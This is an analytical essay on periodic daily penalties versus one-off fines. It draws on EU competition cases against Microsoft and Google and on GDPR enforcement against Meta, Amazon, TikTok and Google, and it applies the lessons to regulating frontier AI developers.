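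A regulator can limit the problem by setting the cap well above anything the firm could gain. It can also impose a new penalty when the old one runs out, as German authorities can with *Zwangsgeld*.

### Appeals and settlements

A firm that would otherwise comply may rationally delay if it hopes to win in court. Beres gives the example of a witness who would lose 40 units by testifying and 72 by serving a full jail term for refusing. Without an appeal, the witness testifies. But if an appeal takes six months and has an 80% chance of success, a witness who refuses loses 24 units from the time in jail and has a one-in-five chance of losing another 40 by having to testify, for an expected loss of 32. The witness therefore refuses, and testifies only if the appeal fails. In a real case Beres describes, a witness held out for twenty months and agreed to testify shortly after a judge rejected his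 appeal.

The effect can be larger with financial penalties, because a court can cancel a debt or order a refund but cannot give a witness back six months in jail. If Larkfield thinks the chance that a court will cancel the whole penalty is better than one in three, the expected cost of the €3 million rate falls below €2 million, and the firm gains by delaying. Quick court decisions would help by limiting how long the firm can delay in the hope of a cancellation.

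A settlement can do the same damage. *Games Civil Contemnors Play* (Beres 1995) describes a judge who can release a witness who seems unlikely ever to testify. Even a witness who would rather testify than go to jail may then pretend to be stubborn. A lenient judge may pretend to be tough, and if neither backs down, the witness goes to jail and the judge gets no testimony. Beres proposed fixed jail terms that would end early only if the witness complied, so that bluffing would be pointless.

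The Commission can set a lower final amount, which allows similar bargaining. Microsoft, which had partly complied, owed about 63% of the total at the full daily rates. If Larkfield expected to pay the same proportion, a €3 million daily rate would cost it about €1.9 million a day, just under its daily gain.

Reducing the penalty for firms that comply gives them less reason to comply quickly if they can claim the reduction at any time, because they will treat it as a discount on every day of delay. A reduction that shrank each week would avoid this.

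A good reason to keep some discretion is that a firm may miss a deadline through no fault of its own. In French financial supervision, as in the French courts, the body that sets the final amount must consider the difficulties the firm met. French Business Law's *Article R612-52 of the French Monetary and Financial Code* limits the daily amount to €15,000 and requires the penalty to be dropped or reduced if an unrelated cause explains the delay. Forgiving days when compliance was impossible need not weaken the pressure on other firms, as long as the regulator can tell real obstacles from invented ones. That is hard when the firm knows far more than the regulator about how long a technical fix should take.

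### A price for delay

A firm facing a daily penalty can still choose not to comply. *Does astreinte belong to enforcement?* explains that under the French version, nobody physically forces the defendant to comply, though the total penalty may reach millions of euros. If the daily rate is too low, the firm can pay it as the price of continuing the breach.

Many economists would not call that a failure. Becker asked "how many offenses should be permitted" because he thought preventing all of them could cost more than it was worth. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, who developed this approach, showed that a penalty should equal the harm divided by the chance that the offender has to pay. If a day without the safeguard causes €1 million of harm and Larkfield is certain to pay, the right penalty is €1 million a day. At that rate, Larkfield would continue only if a day's sales were worth more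 to it than the harm they did to others.

A penalty meant to make a firm comply has to exceed what the firm gains from the breach, regardless of the harm the breach causes. University of Texas School of Law's *Cour de Cassation — Contract Law — Damages — Astreinte* summarises a 1959 case in which France's highest civil court accepted that the amount due under an *astreinte* did not have to match the creditor's loss, because the *astreinte* was also meant to overcome the debtor's reluctance to perform.

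Basing a daily penalty on harm, as economists propose, works best when someone can measure the harm. When the breach is a missing safeguard against a rare catastrophe, nobody can estimate the harm of one more day with much confidence, so the regulator would mostly be guessing. It can at least try to estimate what the developer gains by delaying, using sales figures and the cost of the fix.

If the regulator is unsure what rate to set, setting it too high is usually a smaller mistake than setting it too low. A firm that can comply in time never pays the high rate, whereas a low rate has no effect on a firm that prefers to delay. This is true only if the order is clear. If Larkfield can't tell what would satisfy the regulator, a very high rate could lead it to withdraw a model that needed only a small change.

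### Using past compliance

A regulator whose maximum penalties are low can also get compliance by changing how it treats a firm after a breach. The economist Winston Harrington proposed this in 1988 to explain a pattern in US environmental enforcement that *Regulatory dealing* describes. Firms complied much of the time, even though the Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued the violations it saw and the expected penalties were small compared with the cost of complying.

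In Harrington's model, the regulator puts firms into two groups with different chances of inspection and different fines. A firm caught in a breach moves to the stricter group, and can return to the lenient one if inspectors find that it complies. Suppose a firm in the strict group would spend €1.5 million a month on compliance and faces an expected fine of €1 million a month if it doesn't comply. The fine alone is too small to make it comply, but it will do so if complying also improves its chance of returning to the lenient group and it values that improved chance at more than €500,000 a month. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) later tested Harrington's model in a laboratory in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*.

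The drawback is that the regulator gets compliance from the firms it watches closely by tolerating breaches by others. Firms want to return to the lenient group because they can get away with more there. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, also showed that the result may not hold when compliance costs differ between firms and the regulator does not know them. *Regulatory dealing* offers another explanation of the same puzzle, that the agency tolerates some breaches in return for better compliance elsewhere.

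Such bargains would be risky for frontier AI. A regulator might reasonably overlook a late document if the developer tightened its security in return, but overlooking a missing test for dangerous capabilities would be much harder to justify. The regulator could still reward a good record with fewer routine inspections, though it would have less to offer if it had to monitor compliance with every important duty closely anyway.

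## What did periodic penalties achieve in EU competition law?

Microsoft appears to be the only company that the European Commission has charged a periodic penalty for disobeying an antitrust order. The penalties ran for 675 days, from December 2005 to October 2007. In that time Microsoft improved its technical documents and cut its prices more than once, but it complied fully only after losing its main court case. The Commission threatened Google with a daily penalty in 2017 and 2018. Google changed its practices by the deadline both times, though many of its rivals thought the changes helped them little.

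### The Commission's powers

Article 23 of Regulation 1/2003, in the text published by EUR-Lex (2009), lets the Commission fine a firm for breaking the competition rules only if the firm acted intentionally or negligently. The same applies to the smaller fines, up to 1% of turnover, for giving misleading answers or obstructing an inspection. Article 24, on periodic penalties, has no such requirement. At the maximum rate of 5% of average daily turnover per day, a periodic penalty would take 730 days to reach the limit on fines, which is 10% of annual turnover.

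Under the 2006 fining guidelines, a fine grows with the length of the infringement, but in steps. A period of less than six months counts as half a year, and anything between six months and a year counts as a full one. If the yearly amount is €150 million, the day on which an infringement passes the six-month mark adds €75 million to the fine, and the next day adds nothing. (In later cases the Commission has tended to count actual months or days, which gives a steadier incentive to stop.)

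The two articles also cover different kinds of disobedience. Article 23 lets the Commission fine a firm for breaking a binding commitment or an interim order, but it does not mention disobeying a final order to end an infringement. In that case, the Commission must either use a periodic penalty or prove that the firm is still breaking the competition rules themselves.

The Commission must give a firm a hearing before it fixes the final amount of a periodic penalty, but not before it sets the daily rate. It can therefore threaten a firm with a penalty much faster than it can make the firm pay.

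### The Microsoft case

Office networks use servers to store files, run printers and manage user accounts. Since October 1998 Microsoft had refused to tell rival makers of server software how Windows computers communicate with these servers. In 2004 the Commission ordered Microsoft to disclose this information in complete and accurate documents and to license it on reasonable terms, but Microsoft met neither requirement.

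The European Commission included a dated history of the dispute in its 2008 decision, which makes it possible to set each official step beside Microsoft's response:

| Date | Commission or court | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | Commission orders disclosure within 120 days and fines Microsoft €497 million | Appeals, and asks the court to suspend the order |
| December 2004 | Court refuses to suspend it | Sends the Commission its technical documents, then draft licences and a pricing method |
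| November 2005 | Commission threatens €2 million a day from 15 December | Had lowered its prices four weeks earlier; on the deadline, sends reports defending them |
| July 2006 | Commission fixes €280.5 million for poor documents and raises the rate to €3 million from August | Cuts many royalties by a further 30% or more on 24 August |
| March 2007 | Commission sends formal objections to the prices | Cuts the royalty for unpatented information to 0.5% of a licensee's revenue in May |
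| 17 September 2007 | Court upholds the 2004 order | Promises to take any steps still needed |
| 22 October 2007 | Commission accepts that Microsoft now complies | Replaces the 0.5% royalty with a single payment of €10,000 |
| February 2008 | Commission fixes €899 million for the 488 days to 21 October 2007 | Appeals |
| June 2012 | General Court cuts this to €860 million | |

The 2005 decision set a flat penalty of €2 million a day, but the Commission later treated that figure as a maximum. The €899 million penalty came to €1.84 million a day, about a third of the €5.37 million that Microsoft's latest turnover would have allowed. The Commission took into account the price cut of May 2007 and the fact that it had examined only Microsoft's charges for unpatented information, not those for patent licences. It also imposed no penalty for the prices Microsoft had asked between December 2005 and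 June 2006, although it had kept the right to do so.

The General Court reduced the penalty by €39 million in 2012 because the Commission had accepted, in a letter of June 2005, that Microsoft could restrict the distribution of some open-source products (software whose code anyone may read and change) until the court ruled on the 2004 decision. The reduction was small because the court thought this restriction accounted for only a marginal part of the harm.

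### What made Microsoft comply?

The €899 million penalty cannot have made Microsoft comply, because the Commission set the amount four months after Microsoft had complied. Mallesons' *Software giant fined 860 million euros for failure to comply* (2012) wrongly places Microsoft's compliance after the 2008 penalty. If the periodic penalties worked, it was through the liability that was building up before Microsoft complied.

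The best evidence that periodic penalties led to compliance comes from the documents Microsoft had to produce. When Competition Commissioner Neelie Kroes announced the first penalty, she said that Microsoft was now devoting substantial resources to compliance, and regretted that it had not done so two years earlier, before it faced imminent fines (*Speech Neelie Kroes op persconferentie over op te leggen boetes aan Microsoft*, 2006). Microsoft had told the press that about 300 engineers were working on the task. The Commission imposed no penalties for poor documents for any period after 20 June 2006, and in October 2007 it judged them substantially complete (press release reproduced in SCL, *Microsoft v EU*, 2007).

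In Microsoft's *Statement on July 12 Fine Announced by European Commission* (2006), its general counsel, Brad Smith, blamed the delay on a lack of clarity in the original decision and pointed to two years of good-faith efforts. Kroes called the decision "crystal clear". Both had an interest in their version. Even if the order was unclear at first, that does not explain why so much of the staff effort came after the Commission had named a daily rate.

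The penalties seem to have done more to lower Microsoft's prices than the date of final compliance suggests. Microsoft had wanted 2.98% of a licensee's revenue for the unpatented information, according to Kroes's speech announcing the second penalty (Kroes, 2008, *Toespraak Eurocommissaris Kroes over opgelegde boete microsoft*). By May 2007 it was asking 0.5%. About five-sixths of the cut in the royalty rate came before the September judgment, and the reductions followed soon after the Commission applied new pressure, first by raising the daily penalty rate and then by issuing formal objections.

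The partial price cuts did very little for competition, however. The Commission found that before 22 October 2007 no competitor had taken a licence to build a rival server operating system. The companies that did take licences were making products that did not compete directly with Microsoft's. The order was meant to let rivals use the information, so price cuts that still left it too expensive for them were not enough, even if they looked like progress towards compliance.

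Full compliance came 35 days after the judgment. Microsoft (2007) linked the two in a statement on the day it complied, saying that when the court ruled in September it had committed to taking any further steps needed to comply. Kroes credited two court decisions and the daily penalties together. Guy Leigh, a competition lawyer whose comment SCL printed alongside the press release, thought Microsoft might simply have had enough, given the time and money already spent on the case and the uncertainty of a further appeal.

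The effects of the judgment and the penalties are hard to separate, because if the court had annulled the order, the penalties for disobeying it would almost certainly have been annulled too. Until September 2007, each day of delay would cost Microsoft money only if it lost. In Chillin'Competition's *Case T-167/08, Microsoft v European Commission* (2012), the competition lawyer Alfonso Lamadrid read the later judgment as agreeing with the Commission that Microsoft had deliberately held back, hoping that the court would annul the order. Once the court had upheld the order, further delay would only have increased the penalties.

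In a letter of June 2005, the Commission agreed that Microsoft could keep some restrictions on open-source developers until the judgment, although in 2007 it described those developers as virtually the only alternative to Microsoft left for customers. The date when Microsoft complied with that part of the order therefore reflects what the Commission had accepted as well as what Microsoft was willing to do.

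The Commission justified the daily rate by Microsoft's size and by how far the delay had weakened the order, but its decisions also contain figures for a rough estimate of whether the rate was high enough to make delay unprofitable. Microsoft's sales of the server systems in question were $4,579 million in 2005. If they earned the same margin as its whole server division, about 32%, the profit was around $4 million a day. The daily penalty of €2 million was worth about $2.5 million. On these products alone, delay would have been profitable only if complying meant losing more than 60% of that profit, or if Microsoft thought it had a good chance of never paying the penalty.

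But Microsoft may have been protecting more than its server business. Maurits Dolmans, a lawyer who acted against the company, argued in a comment on Lamadrid's article that withholding the information helped preserve the Windows monopoly on desktop computers. Desktop Windows was earning roughly $26 million a day. If delay protected even a tenth of that, it covered the whole penalty. Carlo Piana, a lawyer for the Free Software Foundation Europe, which supported the Commission in the case, said in *Commission to Microsoft* that the 2006 penalty seemed neither early nor high.

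### What did "reasonable" mean?

The 2004 decision set no price but required that Microsoft's charges not reflect "strategic value", meaning what a rival would pay merely because its products had to work with Windows. In May 2005, after talks with the Commission, Microsoft added pricing principles to its licences. These allowed it to charge for technology that was innovative in its own right, with the charge judged against the market price of comparable technology.

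The two sides then spent more than two years arguing over how innovative the technology was. Microsoft relied on studies by PricewaterhouseCoopers, which compared its licences with others that charged 10–15% of revenue. The Commission objected that the other licences included source code, which is worth far more than a description of how programs communicate, and that much comparable information was free. It eventually concluded that 166 of the 173 unpatented technologies were not innovative.

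On 2 March 2007, the day after the Commission sent its objections, Microsoft asked what exact rates it would have to charge. The Commission replied six days later that its job was only to check whether the price Microsoft chose was reasonable, not to set one.

Microsoft argued in court that nobody should have to pay a penalty for missing a target the regulator would not reveal. The General Court rejected this, in passages quoted by Courthouse News. It held that lawmakers can attach penalties to imprecise terms as long as the firm can work out, if necessary with help from the courts, which conduct would make it liable. It found the pricing principles, which Microsoft had helped to write, precise enough for that. The judges added that competition law depends on imprecise terms such as "abuse", and that the Commission can fine firms for abuse without first telling them exactly what to avoid.

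Microsoft also said that it was not really free to choose a price if the Commission could penalise it for setting it too high. According to Mondaq's *General Court issues judgment on Microsoft compliance case*, the Court accepted that several prices might have been reasonable, but saw this as a reason for the Commission not to pick one. If Microsoft had wanted an earlier ruling, it could have supplied complete documents, settled on its prices and waited for a decision to challenge, instead of gradually lowering the prices during a long negotiation.

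This last point helps firms less than it seems to, because a firm cannot challenge the decision that sets a daily rate. Microsoft could have tested its prices in court only by charging them and letting the Commission fix a penalty. Competition Bulletin's *"Imprecise legal concepts" are no excuse* also criticises the Court for never asking why the Commission let the talks go on for so long if it thought Microsoft was behaving so badly. It adds that the Court treated periodic penalties like fines, although a regulator dealing with one firm's continuing conduct is better placed to spell out what the firm should do.

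Lamadrid was less troubled, because he thought that after all the letters and explanations, Microsoft knew at least as much about its duties as a dominant firm usually knows about the ban on abuse. That seems right as a defence of the penalty's fairness. It is a weaker defence of the penalty as a way to get quick results, since a penalty cannot make a firm comply faster when the two sides disagree about what compliance means. The AI Act's requirement of "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable models could lead to the same sort of dispute. A regulator that wanted a fast fix would do better to order specific measures, such as limiting which employees can copy the model weights.

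### Google: the threat alone

In June 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results. It gave Google 90 days to treat rival services equally or face a periodic penalty of up to the legal maximum. That maximum was about $12 million a day, based on the 2016 revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

Google met the deadline. From 28 September it ran Google Shopping as a separate unit that had to bid against rival comparison services for places in the box of product adverts above its search results. Like Microsoft, it had appealed against the decision, but it complied without waiting for the judgment.

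Many rivals disliked the remedy. Foundem, a British comparison site whose complaint helped start the case, argued that an auction was not equal treatment. A rival that won a place paid Google for it, while Google Shopping's bids stayed within the same corporate group. Most clicks on the adverts also took shoppers directly to a retailer rather than to the comparison site that had placed the advert. A 2020 study by the consultancy Lademann & Associates found that very little of the traffic from these boxes reached rival comparison sites. Google replied that the auction was working and that hundreds of comparison services used it. The Commission kept the remedy under review but never imposed a periodic penalty.

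The Android case went much the same way. In July 2018 the Commission fined Google €4.34 billion, mainly for making phone manufacturers install its search app and browser if they wanted its app store. It again gave the company 90 days to comply and threatened a daily penalty if it didn't. That October, Google began to license the app store in Europe separately from Search and Chrome, charging a fee for the license, which had been free. It also let manufacturers sell phones that used modified versions of Android alongside their other phones.

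Changes that users could see took longer. Google started offering them a choice of search engines and browsers in 2019. In 2020 it introduced a choice screen for new phones, and search engines had to bid for a place on it. Smaller search engines such as DuckDuckGo and Ecosia objected to the auction, which Google dropped in 2021, about three years after the decision. Francesco Decarolis, Muxin Li and Filippo Paternollo later compared European users with those in Russia and Turkey, where regulators had also acted against Google's defaults. Google lost much less of the search market in Europe than in Russia, where it faced a strong local competitor, Yandex.

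It is unclear whether the threat of a daily penalty made Google comply where a fine alone would not have. Google acted just before each deadline, which suggests that the threat mattered. But it had also just received two of the largest antitrust fines in EU history, and ignoring the orders would have risked more. Compliance was probably also less damaging for Google than for Microsoft, which had to give its rivals information that they could use against it. Google could meet the deadline with an auction that brought in money.

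In both cases the Commission ordered a result and left the method to Google. A daily penalty gives such a firm a strong reason to do enough by the deadline to avoid paying, but no reason to choose the most effective method unless the regulator is ready to reject a weak one and start the penalty. The Commission never did this with Google, perhaps because it would have had to prove that the auctions broke the order.

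### A broken promise and missing documents

The Commission penalised Microsoft again in 2013, this time with a one-off fine of €561 million. To settle an earlier case, Microsoft had promised to show European Windows users a screen on which they could choose a web browser. The screen appeared in March 2010, and by that November people had used it to download 84 million browsers, according to SCL's *Microsoft Fined by EU Commission*. An update to Windows 7 then left the screen out, and some 15 million users did not see it between May 2011 and July 2012. The fine was the Commission's first for breaking a binding commitment.

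A periodic penalty would have done little here. The Commission had relied on Microsoft to report on its own compliance and did not discover the omission for more than a year. When it did, Microsoft blamed a technical error and restored the screen, so a daily penalty would have had hardly any delay left to shorten. A fine could still punish the fourteen months of non-compliance and give Microsoft a reason to check its next update more carefully.

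Daily penalties suit requests for documents much better, because the Commission can specify exactly what it wants and both sides can tell when the company has provided it. In 2017 the Commission threatened the chipmaker Qualcomm with €580,000 a day if it did not answer a long list of questions. In May 2020 it threatened Facebook with €8 million a day unless the company handed over every internal document containing certain search terms.

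Facebook went to court, arguing that the terms were broad enough to capture employees' medical details and other private material. That October, the President of the General Court let Facebook withhold irrelevant documents containing sensitive personal data until the two sides had agreed on a protected way to examine them. The Court dismissed Facebook's challenge in 2023. So even a clear request backed by a large daily penalty can take months to enforce if it covers more than the regulator needs.

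### How often has the Commission charged one?

The Commission has imposed periodic penalties for disobeying an antitrust order twice, both times on Microsoft. Kroes said in 2006 that the Commission had never had to do this before, and a European Commission (2012) memo described the General Court's ruling on the second penalty as the first of its kind.

The Commission has fixed a few other periodic penalties in competition cases, for failing to cooperate with investigations rather than for disobeying orders to change conduct. In 1988, for example, it fixed one of 55,000 ECU (the predecessor of the euro) against the German chemical company Hoechst, which had kept inspectors out of its offices for several weeks.

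By comparison, the Commission took 225 enforcement decisions between May 2004 and August 2024 and imposed more than €42 billion in fines, according to Risk & Compliance's *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework* (2024). Microsoft's two periodic penalties came to €1.14 billion after the court's reduction. Many of the 225 decisions accepted commitments or punished cartels that had already ended, so there was no continuing breach for a daily penalty to stop, and the decisions are not a fair measure of how often firms obey.

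The low count could mean that the threat is usually enough, since a company that complies in time pays nothing. It could also mean that the Commission avoids using periodic penalties. A 2012 news report, reposted by Techvines (2012), said that the Commission would prefer not to use them again. The work involved in the Microsoft case could explain this reluctance. To penalise Microsoft for its prices alone, the Commission needed a monitoring trustee, outside technical experts, several rounds of questions to other companies and a 300-paragraph decision, which it then had to defend in court for four years. National authorities have sometimes been quicker to impose periodic penalties, as the Dutch competition authority was with Apple in 2022.

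## What does the GDPR record show about fines and daily penalties?

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has produced some of Europe's largest one-off fines but only a few daily penalties. Regulators have imposed more than €7 billion in fines since the law took effect in May 2018. Ireland's regulator, which supervises most of the big technology companies, has collected less than half a percent of the fines it has imposed. Companies that changed their practices usually did so after an order issued with the fine, often before paying anything.

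The daily penalties had mixed results. Google added a button for refusing cookies, Meta kept using Norwegians' data while a penalty accrued, and the facial-recognition company Clearview AI reportedly ignored its penalty.

### Fines in EU law, daily penalties in national law

For the more serious breaches, Article 83 of the GDPR lets a national regulator fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under Article 58 the regulator can also order the company to change how it uses personal data, or to stop using it. The GDPR has no daily penalty for ignoring such an order, but it allows countries to give their regulators extra powers. French, Dutch and Luxembourg regulators can attach a daily penalty to an order. So can the regulator in Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is outside the EU.

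When a case affects several countries, the regulator where the company has its main European office normally takes the lead. Ireland's regulator leads for Meta, Google and TikTok, and Luxembourg's for Amazon. The speed of GDPR enforcement against these companies therefore depends heavily on the regulators and courts of two small countries.

### Years to a decision

The law firm DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) counted €7.1 billion in fines up to 10 January 2026. Nine of the ten largest were against big technology companies, and Ireland had imposed eight of the ten. These are some of the main cases, including a Google fine from later in 2026:

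| Company and subject | Fine | Inquiry opened | Decision | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, data transfers to the US | €1.2 billion | 2020 | May 2023 | Under appeal in April 2026 |
| Amazon, targeted advertising | €746 million | 2019 | July 2021 | Court annulled the fine in March 2026 |
| TikTok, data transfers to China | €530 million | 2021 | April 2025 | Court upheld the breach in June 2026 but sent back the order |
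| Google, location data | €403 million | 2020 | September 2026 | Google went to court in November 2026 |
| Meta, legal ground for targeted advertising | €390 million | 2018 | December 2022 | Under appeal in April 2026 |
| WhatsApp (owned by Meta), privacy information | €225 million | 2018 | August 2021 | Under appeal in April 2026 |

The Google case took longest. Some of the complaints behind it dated from 2018, according to The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026). Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) opened its inquiry in February 2020 and looked only at what Google had done up to that month. It reached a decision more than six and a half years later, after Google had changed several of its practices, and gave the company six months to fix whatever was still wrong.

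A fine that arrives so late can shorten the breach only if the company expects it and acts early. Google may have done that, but it was also facing complaints, press coverage and other regulators, so its early changes are weak evidence of the fine's effect.

### Why so little money has arrived

In Ireland, a data protection fine is not payable until a court confirms it. A company has 28 days to appeal (The Irish Times, *How Ireland's regulators are taking action against Big Tech*, 2026). If it appeals, the regulator cannot collect anything until the case is over. If it doesn't, the regulator must still ask a court to confirm the fine, and the company then has another 28 days to pay.

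Ireland's Data Protection Commission had imposed €4.04 billion in fines by 20 April 2026 and collected about €20 million, according to its own list, *Fines*. A single Meta fine from 2022 accounts for €17 million of the amount collected. Twitter has paid €450,000, and most of the other payments came from banks, health services and public bodies. Every other fine on a large technology company was under appeal. The Google fine brings the total imposed to about €4.5 billion, and the amount paid is still around €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

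Regulators could still collect most of the money, since the companies are challenging the fines in court and may lose. But the delay makes the fines cheaper. WhatsApp had still not had to pay its €225 million fine four years and eight months after the decision. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that wait cuts the fine's value to about €144 million, unless WhatsApp has to pay interest. An appeal therefore makes financial sense even for a company that expects to lose, as long as its lawyers cost less than it gains by waiting.

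Britain has had similar delays. In 2023, the UK regulator fined TikTok £12.7 million over children's data. TikTok did not agree to pay until September 2026, after dropping an appeal, according to The News International's *TikTok drops appeal, agrees to pay £12.7m child data fine* (2026).

### When the court suspends the order too

In Ireland, appealing a GDPR decision automatically suspends the fine but not the order to change the company's practices. A company that wants to delay those changes must separately persuade a judge, as TikTok did.

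The Irish regulator had ordered TikTok to stop transferring European users' data to China unless it brought the transfers into line with the GDPR within six months. TikTok told the High Court that obeying would cost it billions of euros, most of which it could not recover if it later won. The regulator answered that the rights of 159 million monthly users were at risk. According to Irish Legal News' *High Court*, the judge found the evidence of TikTok's losses "robust" and the possible harm to users "far from certain". In November 2025 he suspended the order, on condition that TikTok told its users about the decision and tried to have its appeal heard by March 2026. Reuters reported that the Supreme Court agreed in April.

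The High Court then upheld the finding that TikTok had broken the law, but told the regulator to reconsider the order, so TikTok could still go on sending the data. The regulator explained that it had not clearly shown how it weighed some of TikTok's arguments (Halpin, *Irish regulator reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling*). If the regulator decides on new sanctions, the process starts over and TikTok can appeal again.

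A daily penalty would not have helped here, because a company owes nothing for disobeying an order that a court has suspended. An AI developer could also use the judge's reasoning. A court can refund a penalty, but it usually can't restore the sales a company lost by withdrawing a model. If the order is meant to prevent a rare catastrophe, the developer can argue that its losses are certain while the catastrophe is not. The regulator's best answer is that a catastrophe would also be irreversible and would do far more harm than the lost sales.

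Irish companies cannot easily have a regulator's decision suspended before trial. The Supreme Court confirmed that they must show a "strong case", according to the law firm Matheson's *Raising the bar*.

When Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, fined Amazon in July 2021, it also gave the company six months to change its advertising practices or face a penalty of €746,000 a day, 0.1% of the fine. Amazon's appeal put the fine on hold but not the daily penalty, so the company asked a judge to suspend the order (Bloomberg, *Amazon Asks to Halt Daily Penalty Threat Over Data Rule Breach*, 2021).

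The judge suspended the order four weeks before the deadline. He ruled that it was not "sufficiently clear, precise and without uncertainty" for Amazon to obey in time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Fends Off Extra Privacy Fines After Record Penalty in EU* (2021). The EU's General Court had been more tolerant of vague wording in Microsoft's case, but it was deciding years afterwards whether a penalty was lawful. A judge asked to suspend an order has to decide quickly, and unclear wording gives the company an easy argument.

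Amazon had begun asking users for consent by a hearing in January 2026, and the CNPD accepted that the company now complied. Paperjam's *CNPD decision against Amazon overturned* (2026) reported that the court declared the order and the daily penalty moot. If the penalty had run from the original deadline until that hearing, it would have totalled almost €1.1 billion, more than the fine.

The court also annulled the fine, although it agreed that Amazon had broken the law. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that regulators can fine a company under the GDPR only if it acted intentionally or negligently, and the CNPD had not examined whether Amazon did. A periodic penalty under Article 75c of the AI Act would not have this problem, because it does not depend on fault.

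### Did the large fines change what companies do?

Some companies changed their practices while they were still challenging their fines in court. WhatsApp rewrote its European privacy policy in November 2021, within three months of its fine, because the Irish regulator had ordered it to give users more information. It had appealed against the fine and still has not paid it.

The CNPD (2026) takes credit for Amazon's move to consent, saying that its main regulatory action "has borne fruit". That is plausible, but a judge had suspended the CNPD's order in 2021, and before Amazon made the change, it lost its first appeal and the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a similar practice at Meta. The CNPD's action, the lost appeal or the Meta ruling could have persuaded Amazon that it could not keep its old approach.

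Meta's record fine of €1.2 billion did not end its transfers of personal data to the US. The Irish regulator gave Meta five months to suspend them, but before the deadline the European Commission approved a new legal framework for such transfers, and Meta could continue them.

In these cases, the order to comply seems to have mattered more than the amount of the fine. WhatsApp could comply by rewriting a document, and did so quickly. TikTok said that complying would cost billions, and fought the order through three rounds in court. The fines may still have made other companies more careful from the start, though this effect is hard to observe.

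### Meta and the Norwegian penalty

The GDPR requires a company to have one of six legal grounds for using personal data. Over five and a half years, Meta relied on three of them in turn for targeted advertising, switching as regulators and courts rejected the previous one.

When the GDPR took effect in May 2018, Meta began to argue that it needed people's data to perform its contract with them because personalised adverts were part of the service, and complaints followed at once. In December 2022 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, rejected that argument. The Irish regulator then imposed the €390 million fine and gave Meta three months to comply.

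In April 2023 Meta switched to "legitimate interest" as its legal ground for using personal data. This ground lets a company use data without consent when its reasons outweigh the interests of the people concerned. On 4 July the Court of Justice held, in a German case, that legitimate interest would not normally cover personalised advertising without consent.

Norway's regulator, Datatilsynet, did not wait for Ireland to act on that judgment and used an urgent GDPR procedure that lets a national regulator impose temporary measures on its own territory. On 14 July it banned Meta for three months from using Norwegians' data for this kind of advertising on either ground. Meta did not comply by the 4 August deadline, so Datatilsynet imposed a penalty of 1 million kroner (about $98,500) a day from 14 August, a month after the ban (Reuters, *Norway fines Facebook owner Meta over privacy breaches*,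 2023).

Meta had by then announced that it intended to ask European users for consent. Tobias Judin of Datatilsynet welcomed this but pointed out that Meta was still using the data unlawfully, according to The Local's *Norway to fine Facebook owner Meta one million kroner a day* (2023). Meta continued to do so after the penalty took effect.

The daily penalty was probably too low to change Meta's behaviour. ITPro's *Meta faces $100,000 daily fine for harvesting user data to power ads* reports that the penalty was due to end by 3 November. It could therefore reach at most 82 million kroner, or about $8 million. Meta's worldwide sales in 2022 averaged around $320 million a day. Norway accounts for only a small part of that, but Meta was unlikely to redesign its advertising for the whole of Europe a few weeks early to save $8 million.

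The ban was more useful than the penalty because it let Norway seek a Europe-wide decision. In September Datatilsynet asked the EDPB to make the ban permanent and extend it to all the countries that apply the GDPR. By then the Irish regulator had found that Meta was not complying with the previous December's orders, according to the board's statement in Clym's *EDPB publishes urgent binding decision banning Meta's behavioral advertising within the EEA*. On 27 October the board adopted its *Urgent Binding Decision 01/2023* (2023), which required Ireland to impose the wider ban within two weeks.

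Three days later Meta announced that European users could consent to targeted adverts or pay for a version without them, a choice that later caused it legal problems under the Digital Markets Act. The timing suggests that the threat of losing targeted advertising across Europe mattered much more than the Norwegian penalty. But Meta had been planning some form of consent since the summer, so the board's decision may have mainly affected the timing.

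In June 2024 Norway's privacy appeals board ruled, on Meta's appeal, that Datatilsynet could not impose daily fines in cross-border cases, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Norway*. Datatilsynet had been able to ban the practice quickly, but it lacked the power to enforce the ban with daily fines. Lawmakers who want national regulators to act urgently against a large foreign company would need to give them both powers explicitly.

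### The French cookie orders

France's regulator, the CNIL, got a quicker result with an even smaller threat. Google and Facebook let visitors to their websites accept cookies (small files that can track people online) with one click, but required several to refuse. In January 2022 the CNIL announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook. It gave each company three months to make refusing as easy as accepting, or pay €100,000 for each day after that, the maximum daily penalty French law lets the CNIL charge.

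In April 2022 Google introduced a "Reject all" button, first in France and then in the rest of Europe. Facebook's cookie banner now also has a button for declining optional cookies.

The daily rate can't have been the main reason Google complied. Its parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $700 million a day in 2021, so it could have paid €100,000 a day indefinitely. The €150 million fine was a better reason to take the CNIL seriously, because the regulator could have imposed another. The daily penalty added a deadline for Google to act.

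The order was also easy to obey and to check. Google knew what the CNIL wanted, its engineers could build it in weeks, and anyone could visit the website to see whether the button was there. Google couldn't argue that the order was unclear, as Amazon could about its own, or that obeying would cost billions, as TikTok could.

The CNIL could also act alone, without waiting for Ireland, because it treated cookies as a matter for France's separate e-privacy rules, to which the GDPR's system of lead regulators does not apply. These fines are therefore not strictly GDPR fines, and DLA Piper warns that its total for France may include such cases.

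The order did not prevent further violations by Google. In September 2025 the CNIL fined the company €325 million over adverts in Gmail and the cookies it placed when people created an account. The regulator again threatened a penalty of €100,000 a day, this time if Google did not comply within six months. A daily penalty can secure a particular change, but the company has no reason to look for similar problems elsewhere in its products unless it also expects to be penalised for those.

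### AI developers

Data protection regulators have also acted against AI developers, sometimes without a fine. In August 2024 the Irish regulator asked the High Court to stop X, formerly Twitter, from training its Grok chatbot on Europeans' public posts. Within days, X agreed to suspend the training. The regulator had not finished an investigation and no penalty was accruing, but a court order could have stopped the training almost immediately.

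Ireland opened a further inquiry into X and Grok in February 2026. Brazil's data protection authority used a daily fine to back an order that stopped Meta from training AI on its users' posts.

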